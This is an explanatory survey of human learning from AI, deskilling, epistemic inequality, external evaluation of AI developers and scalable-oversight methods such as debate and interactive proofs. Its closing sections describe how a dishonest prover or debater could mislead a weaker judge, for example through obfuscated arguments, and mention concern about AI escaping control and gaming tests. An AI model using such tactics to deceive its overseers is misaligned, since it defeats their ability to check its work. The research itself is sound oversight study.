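Professional players of the board game Go have had longer to learn from machines, and no researcher chose their lessons. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength became available to the public the next year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move.

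The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the strong programs appeared, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

Several tests by Shin and colleagues count strongly against the idea that players achieved this only by memorising the program's moves. About 40 percent of human moves matched the program's first choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, even though 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21. Players' replies also improved when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. Players may still have memorised general patterns that work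 in many positions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's, so at least some of the change looks like copying.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This comparison is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than the timing alone, which doesn't prove it. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

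People remain far behind go programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares them by Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. No human has exceeded 3,900, and a successor of AlphaGo reached 5,185. At that difference, the standard formula predicts that the human would win about one game in 1,600.

### Putting names to what a network found

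Go players can use a good move without being able to explain it, but scientists usually need a hypothesis they can state and test. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to get such a hypothesis from an opaque predictor. They studied North Carolina judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. A neural network given only a defendant's mug shot predicted these decisions better than age, sex, race and the facial features known from psychology combined. It accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the decisions, but judges are so inconsistent that this was up to half of the variation anyone could predict.

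To find out what the network relied on, the researchers first considered saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. In a trial with a network that estimates age, the map highlighted almost the whole face. They therefore used a second network, which generates realistic faces, to alter a face gradually in ways that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. This gave them pairs of artificial faces that differed in little besides that prediction.

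The researchers then showed the pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher predicted risk, learned the answer and earned money for being right. With practice, their accuracy rose to nearly 70 percent. By comparison, people guessing judges' decisions from pairs of real mug shots were right 51.4 percent of the time. When asked to describe the difference between the faces, over 30 percent of participants said one looked better groomed, according to Bocconi University. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and a second group described the remaining difference as a fuller, heavier face.

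Ludwig and Mullainathan used outsiders because they themselves might have read their own ideas into the faces, as people do with inkblots. A separate group then rated real mug shots for how well-groomed and how heavy-faced the defendants looked. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced. Whether the arrest was for a violent crime made a difference of only 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

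In a supporting experiment by Ludwig and Mullainathan, volunteers playing the judge were more likely to jail a defendant whose photograph had been altered to look less groomed. Real judges may behave differently, and Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown that grooming causes judges to release people. In Sullivan's terms, the procedure produced a hypothesis and removed some of the link uncertainty. Removing the rest would take further studies of real courtrooms.

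In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues began with a network that, like Poplin's, could tell men's retinas from women's. They examined which parts of the images affected its predictions and formed 14 hypotheses about how the retinas differ. Nine held up on a second set of images, and five of those held up again on a third. Men's retinas had, for example, longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling the retinas apart beforehand and did significantly better afterwards.

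The nine hypotheses that failed at some stage are as informative as the five that survived. All 14 had looked reasonable to people studying the network's behaviour, and nobody could have told which to believe without the new images.

### When help leaves people weaker

The people in all of these studies set out to learn from a machine. But most people who use one are trying to get a job done, and some evidence suggests they can lose skills in the process.

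The best-known case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

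This may show a loss of skill, but doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other things may have changed over those months. Examinations done *with* AI after its introduction had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, which was also lower than the earlier rate without it. Either the doctors' skill had declined more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer growths to find.

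Experiments give clearer evidence of how AI affects learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of two AI tutors, or none, while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later, unaided exam. They didn't think they had learned less. The second chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. Its users did 127 percent better in practice than students without AI, and about as well on the exam.

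Adults learning a new skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, though they may have been more curious to begin with.

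The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. A survey can't show whether the confidence led to less critical thinking or the other way around, and people are poor judges of how hard they have thought.

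Scientists may also fail to notice what they haven't learned. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that researchers who rely on AI may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do, or that they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. The procedure in the mug-shot study, for example, can find only influences on judges that show in a photograph, so it would miss the effect of what a defendant said in court. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier psychology and on how scientists describe AI, and they did not measure the illusion in working scientists. However, the Turkish students overestimated what they had learned, which suggests that the risk is real.

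### Practice without the machine

People seem to learn from a machine when they have to attempt the task themselves, see how the machine's answer differs from theirs, and then try again without help. The grandmasters and the people who guessed at pairs of faces did this. Professional Go players do it regularly, because they train with programs and compete without them. But the students with the ordinary chatbot could skip the attempt, and the Polish doctors had the machine's answer on the screen while they were still looking.

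This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies differ in many other ways. World champions can connect a new idea to more existing knowledge than teenagers can, and Go players soon learn from the result of a game whether an idea was any good. Only the Turkish experiment compared two designs of the same kind of help, and the better design prevented a loss but produced no measurable gain on the exam.

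Nobody has reported whether the grandmasters still played AlphaZero's ideas a year later, or whether the Polish doctors' detection rate recovered. The learning experiments covered a few lessons or a single task, while people now use AI every day, over years. Researchers also know little about how to teach people the newest systems' discoveries in mathematics. The Riemann proof, which is not yet fully understood, has no equivalent of a short chess puzzle.

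Hospitals could answer some of these questions themselves. The Polish centres already used AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. If a hospital kept doing this and recorded each doctor's detection rate on the days without AI, it would find out within a few years whether its doctors were losing the skill, and could give them more unaided practice if they were.

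## Who still counts as a knower, and who is shut out?

A doctor who has lost a skill to a machine can practise it again. Humphreys worried about a larger loss, in which people in general stop being the ones whose knowledge matters most in science. Other writers think only some people lose out, because a few companies and agencies hold the data and the models and everyone else has to accept the results. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other, since a company's engineers may know far more than its customers and still not understand their own model.

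### Are people leaving the centre of science?

Humphreys thought that scientific computing would "push humans away from the center" of the search for knowledge. Telescopes had already taken over part of the eye's work, but computers also take over much of the work of representing the world and reasoning about it. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) describes how Humphreys applied this argument to neural networks. Unlike the variables in a climate model, a network's units don't each stand for one thing, and some of the features they jointly represent may match no human concept. Scientists normally translate a machine's results into the terms of their own field so they can judge and correct them. Humphreys argued that if they can't, the machine becomes a scientific authority with its own point of view, which is the anthropocentric predicament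 at its most severe.

Ratti thinks this goes too far and asks how much *epistemic control* scientists keep. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where a person "in the loop" achieves little if that person can't influence or understand the weapon. Control over a scientific method has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the method responds to standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
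- *Tracing*: at least one scientist can follow how the method produced its result, in terms the field accepts.

Each condition is a matter of degree. The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, meets both well because biologists can check every step against agreed benchmarks and explain how the steps led to the outcome. Tracking fails if a network labels scans as cancerous because of a non-medical mark in the image, even if the labels are accurate.

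Ratti argues that whether opacity matters depends on what scientists want. Biologists who want to explain a cancer have to match a model's parts to biological entities and their relations, and the best-performing models have too many parts for that. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can still track the model, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also shape a model long before it forms any internal representation, for example by deciding what would make its data representative and whether to accept patchy records from a poorly served region to achieve that. But Ratti concedes part of Humphreys's position. These models predict well and explain badly, so biologists who adopt them drift towards questions of prediction, and their standards for judging the models are partly shaped by the models themselves.

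In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) defend human knowers by looking at scientists' daily practice. One example is research that predicts a person's brain activity as they look at a picture or read a story. Neuroscientists used to choose the relevant features themselves, such as image brightness or word length. They now get better predictions from the internal activity of a neural network that has processed the same picture or text, though that activity is hard to interpret. Critics compare this to predicting the time on an analogue clock from a digital one, which someone could do perfectly without explaining how either clock works.

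Styger and colleagues agree that the network has taken over the choice of features. But people still choose the pictures, the recording conditions, the network and its training data, and they have new work interpreting the model and looking for bias. People can therefore be displaced to different degrees, and they largely choose how far this goes. Styger and colleagues also make the stronger claim that scientists cannot outsource creating, testing and interpreting a model's outputs to machine learning itself.

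That stronger claim is hard to maintain now. Claude wrote the Riemann proof under Alpöge's guidance and also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that tested the proof. METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's evaluators guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This suggests that AI does a good deal of the designing and testing that both replies to Humphreys rely on, though it doesn't mean that AI does 80 percent of the research. Styger and colleagues could still say that people chose to hand this work over. Ratti would have to concede that many decisions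 about data and measures may also pass to machines, leaving people to set the goals and judge the results.

Humphreys would also have to concede that the Riemann proof doesn't use an alien form of representation. It proves a statement that people wrote for Mathlib, and a reader can inspect any step. By Ratti's conditions, tracking is excellent because so many checkers accept the proof, but tracing largely fails because nobody has yet followed the main argument. So far, mathematicians have given up more of the work than of the authority to decide what counts as a proof.

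### Zuboff's epistemic inequality

Most scientists can't make the choice that Styger and colleagues describe. As they acknowledge, few researchers have the resources to train or even analyse the largest language models, and many organisations offer access only through their own interfaces. A researcher who builds on such a model accepts someone else's design decisions.

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School sees a similar division across society and calls it *epistemic inequality*. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she contrasts what people post and read online with a "shadow text" that companies compile from users' behaviour, such as how long someone pauses over a photograph. Only the companies can read it, and they sell predictions based on it. In her view, a few companies have claimed the knowledge, the right to decide who has it, and the power to choose who decides,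 all without democratic approval.

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow objects that Zuboff takes the companies' sales claims at face value. The companies profit when advertisers believe in their ability to predict and steer behaviour, and Doctorow attributes their power mainly to monopoly. The Fragile Families Challenge supports part of his objection, because predictions were poor even with thousands of facts about each child. But an institution can still do harm by acting on a poor prediction that the person concerned can't challenge.

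### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways people can be wronged as knowers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people can't make sense of a wrong done to them, or explain it to others, because unjust social conditions have deprived them of the necessary concepts. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, people who suffered it found it harder to describe and to find a remedy.

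Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, extend both ideas to data systems. Their main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS, the commercial program that predicts reoffending about as well as a formula that uses two facts. Its makers treat the weight of each input as a trade secret. Rodriguez compared his assessment with those of other prisoners and concluded that one answer had probably produced the bad score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the authorities asking for a reassessment, but nothing changed.

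Symons and Alvarado count Rodriguez's inability to understand the score as a hermeneutical injustice, and the disregard for the letter as a harm to the supervisor's credibility. The board members couldn't examine the formula either, but they took part voluntarily and the score didn't decide their future. The term "hermeneutical" fits only loosely, because Rodriguez had the concepts to describe what had happened but lacked information that the company could have given him.

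Symons and Alvarado also find epistemic injustice among people with much higher status. They imagine a dean deciding whether to make an art historian an offer to stay. The department head would consider the scholar's departure a serious loss, but the dean trusts analytics software that predicts it would not affect the university's reputation. The software may undercount exhibition catalogues and older articles, which matter a great deal in art history. Symons and Alvarado accept that if the software were more reliable, the department head should defer to it and would suffer no injustice. Formulas often do beat experts, so someone has to find out which was more reliable before calling the department head's loss of credibility unjust. The secrecy of the software's method makes that difficult.

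### Canada's visa system

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what the Canadian government has published about an automated system with what visa applicants tell one another. The system sorts applications for temporary resident visas by complexity and can find some applicants eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the system's rules.

For the government's side, Das and colleagues analysed an official impact assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, and only nine of them ask for a long written explanation. For the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups specific to these visas, about 5 percent of the total. They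 found three asymmetries:

- *Epistemic*: the government describes the model as easy to interpret, and it is a decision tree, a series of branching questions. Applicants don't see the questions.
- *Jurisdictional*: the official documents present one procedure for everyone. Applicants suspect that their nationality, the visa office and any earlier visas affect how it treats them.
- *Temporal-relational*: the assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Applicants describe waiting and uncertainty that disrupt jobs, weddings and family care. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her when the baby came.

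Applicants tried to work out the hidden criteria by comparing cases. One wrote that officials had refused a friend a transit visa for a stop of about four hours, partly for lack of money, although the friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. "Is this not enough?" the applicant asked. In such threads, other users recommended providing proof of property and a letter from an employer granting leave, and avoiding any hint of wanting to immigrate. People also shared their waiting times. When the official estimate rose from around 210 days to more than 390, one user reported getting an answer after 270.

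This shared knowledge helps people with typical cases more than people with unusual ones, and it can be wrong. Das and colleagues add that applicants who tailor their documents to what they guess the criteria are may give officers more to check and lengthen delays for others.

The study can't show how much of the trouble comes from the algorithm, because officers made the refusals that puzzled applicants and the posts come from a small, self-selected group. But it shows that the people a model sorts can be unable to see how it works even when its reviewers can. A decision tree is one of the easier models to read, so the main barrier is that the government hasn't published the rules, perhaps to stop people from gaming them.

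### Measuring epistemic unfairness

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, want auditors to be able to put numbers on such harms. They start with the gap between an ideal condition *I*\* and the actual condition *I*:

Δ = |*I*\* − *I*|

For testimonial injustice, *I*\* is how reliable a speaker is and *I* is how much credit the speaker gets. If a driver's reports are right 90 percent of the time but a platform treats them as only 60 percent reliable, the deficit is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

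To describe how credibility, attention or opportunity is spread across a population, Quaresmini and colleagues borrow a family of indices from economics. The Gini index rises as a few people accumulate most of the attention. The dissimilarity index measures how far two groups end up in different places. Suppose a platform puts 60 percent of men's posts but only 20 percent of women's in its main feed, and the rest in a minor one. The dissimilarity is

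½ × (|0.6 − 0.2| + |0.4 − 0.8|) = 0.4

The two indices can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In a simulated network of 100 users in two equal groups, the researchers increased the influence of either one whole group or a random half of all users. Boosting the random half made attention more unequal overall, but boosting one group separated the groups much more. An auditor who looked only at the Gini index would therefore have preferred boosting one group.

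A low score doesn't always mean a system is fair, either. If some speakers are more reliable than others, a system that gives everyone equal credit overrates some and underrates others. Auditors also have to choose a measurable proxy for credibility, such as a driver's platform score. Quaresmini and colleagues warn that a poor proxy could hide the harm it was meant to reveal. They have not yet tested the indices on a real platform.

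### What outside evaluators can see and pass on

An institution that won't publish its evidence can let outsiders examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Under earlier, narrower terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from an internal report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

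Bot Mutiny reports that for the November assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. By contrast, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted.

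*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and shows what public readers can miss. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for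 AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

Only part of the public's ignorance comes from secrecy. METR's staff know what the redacted passages contain, and the public could know too if Anthropic published them. But METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of improvement were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Publication would let other researchers interpret the evidence themselves, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

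Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, but better experiments could narrow the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about the danger that AI systems might escape human control. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring this danger, and they can't easily tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on evaluators' opaque judgment, which is a reason to publish the evidence even when experts disagree about it.

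Even if Anthropic gave METR every parameter of its latest model, METR's staff couldn't follow how those parameters produce a particular answer, and the engineers who trained the model can't either.

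## How can a weaker mind check a stronger one?

METR's staff can test a model's answers without understanding its parameters, because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Few people can find the two prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but most can multiply 83 by 97 on paper to confirm that they are correct. Computer scientists have worked out how much a weak checker can verify, and since 2018 AI researchers have tried to apply these results to systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

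### A random test for matrix products

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a striking example. Suppose a machine multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and returns *C* as the product. *C* has a million entries, and the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each, so repeating the calculation that way would take a billion.

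Freivalds's test checks whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B* without computing that product. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones, then multiplies *B* by *r*, *A* by the result, and *C* by *r*. Each of these three steps takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million. If *C* is the true product, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are always the same list, so if they differ, *C* is wrong.

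A wrong *C* can pass the check by luck. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine returns 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) and *Cr* is (41, 94), which reveals the mistake. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), because the column containing the mistake is multiplied by zero.

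A wrong *C* passes any one round with probability at most one half. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*. In that entry's row, the two lists differ by the error times *r*<sub>*j*</sub>, plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. This difference can't be zero both when *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is 0 and when it is 1, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the mistake. With fresh tosses each round, a wrong matrix passes twenty rounds with probability at most (½)<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a million. The twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the schoolbook total.

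Unlike a developer's accuracy figure, which holds only for cases like those in the test, Freivalds's guarantee holds for any two matrices, even ones chosen to deceive the checker, because the only randomness is in the checker's own coin tosses. But the tosses must stay secret until the machine has returned *C*. If the machine had *r* in advance, it could return a wrong matrix whose errors cancel out in the check.

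### How much harder is finding?

For some problems, the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one seems to be far larger. Imagine a panel of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the panel satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to find a setting that satisfies every rule. Checking a proposed setting means going down the list once, but finding one that works can take a long search, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report).

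Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT. It belongs to the class NP, which contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a program can check quickly. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer quickly without being given a proof. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, finding an answer is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking one.

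In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis is wrong because a faster method exists. An AI system at OpenAI found the refutation, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Impagliazzo, who helped prepare the result for release, called OpenAI's first version "completely unreadable", according to 许.

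The refutation narrowed the gap theorists had assumed between finding and checking, but didn't close it. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. There is a lot of room between polynomial and exponential growth. For example, 2<sup>√*n*</sup> grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but more slowly than any exponential function of *n*.

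If a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, the solution itself is a short proof that one exists. If the puzzle has no solution, no known kind of proof of that is always short. A checker who can ask questions can use an interactive proof instead.

### Questioning an all-powerful prover

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore give her excellent evidence of a difference she can't see.

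This is an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Verifiers can use the same approach to check how many settings satisfy a list of rules, including whether any do. For example, the only rule might be "*x* or *y*", with 1 for on and 0 for off. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when a setting satisfies the rule and 0 when it doesn't. The prover claims that the formula's values for the four settings add up to 3.

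1. The prover adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the result as a formula in *x*: *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = *x* + 1. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the value *g*(5) = 6.
3. The prover sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(5, *y*) = 5 − 4*y*. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
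4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 7, and computes *h*(7) and *f*(5, 7). Both are −23, so the verifier accepts the claim.

If the prover claims that the total is 4, the true formula for *g* fails the check in step 1, so the prover has to send a false one. The verifier accepts only a straight line here, and two different straight lines meet at one point at most. Unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover now has to defend a false value in the next step. At the end, the verifier can calculate the value without help and catch the lie. With 300 switches, a direct count would have to cover 2<sup>300</sup> settings, but this method takes 300 rounds. (The full version uses arithmetic within a large finite set of numbers, and its formulas can be curves of limited complexity.)

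In 1990 the Israeli computer scientist Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer takes. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a game of Go with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. A verifier who could never work out the answer alone can therefore establish it, with a tiny chance of error, by questioning a prover who may be dishonest. The verifier may not learn why the answer is right.

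### Two systems that argue

Interactive proofs need a question in mathematical form. Researchers on *scalable oversight* look for methods that would let a weaker judge evaluate a more capable system's work on ordinary questions too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems against each other. Each system gives an answer to a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie.

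Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

Debate can also expose a mistake in a very long calculation. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below a trillion by one. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and since the two figures must add up to her false total, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half the same way, and after about 40 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and then test whether that number is prime.

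Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between two systems, if both sides play perfectly. The same judge could settle only questions in NP if it checked one system's answer directly.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. If the calculation has *s* elementary steps, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits to identify the step Bob chose, and three more for that step's two inputs and its output. For a trillion steps, this comes to about 43 bits.

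In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4 percent of the digits when those pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time.

### Flaws that nobody can find

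These theorems assume that Bob can always find Alice's mistake, which in the original version could take exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

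A debate that examines one step at a time avoids this work, but it is vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits the claim into a thousand parts, each stating that the number has no factor in a given range. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so at least one part is false. But he would have to find a factor to know which part, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the rules require Bob to name the false part, he loses. Alice may not know which part is false either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

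In their reply, *prover-estimator debate*, Alice breaks the claim into parts, and Bob estimates how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. If neither side can locate it, Alice can't show that any estimate is wrong, and Bob wins. Bob needs little more computing power than Alice.

Some honest arguments also fail under these rules. Suppose the 600-digit number is prime, and Alice splits the claim into the same thousand parts. If Bob rates each part as 99.9 percent probable and independent of the others, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. The conclusion depends on differences in probability too small for anyone to justify. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities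 of the parts don't change the conclusion much. An honest Bob still defeats false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable.

An earlier version of the theorem about this protocol defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper as co-authors. The paper now has a version dated July 2026.

### Experiments with weaker judges

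Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer, often a wrong one, and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges in studies from 2022. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. But the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing hidden evidence.

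*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much debate improved on consultancy, on a 100-point score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

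| Stronger model | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

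A judge that could solve only one puzzle in eight still benefited from debate, so weakness at a task doesn't rule out judging it with help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two pairs with no real gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling solutions apart, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to firmly establish this explanation. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

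The best format may depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, results were 6.3 percent better for the weakest judges but 2.8 and 3.7 percent worse for two stronger groups of judges.

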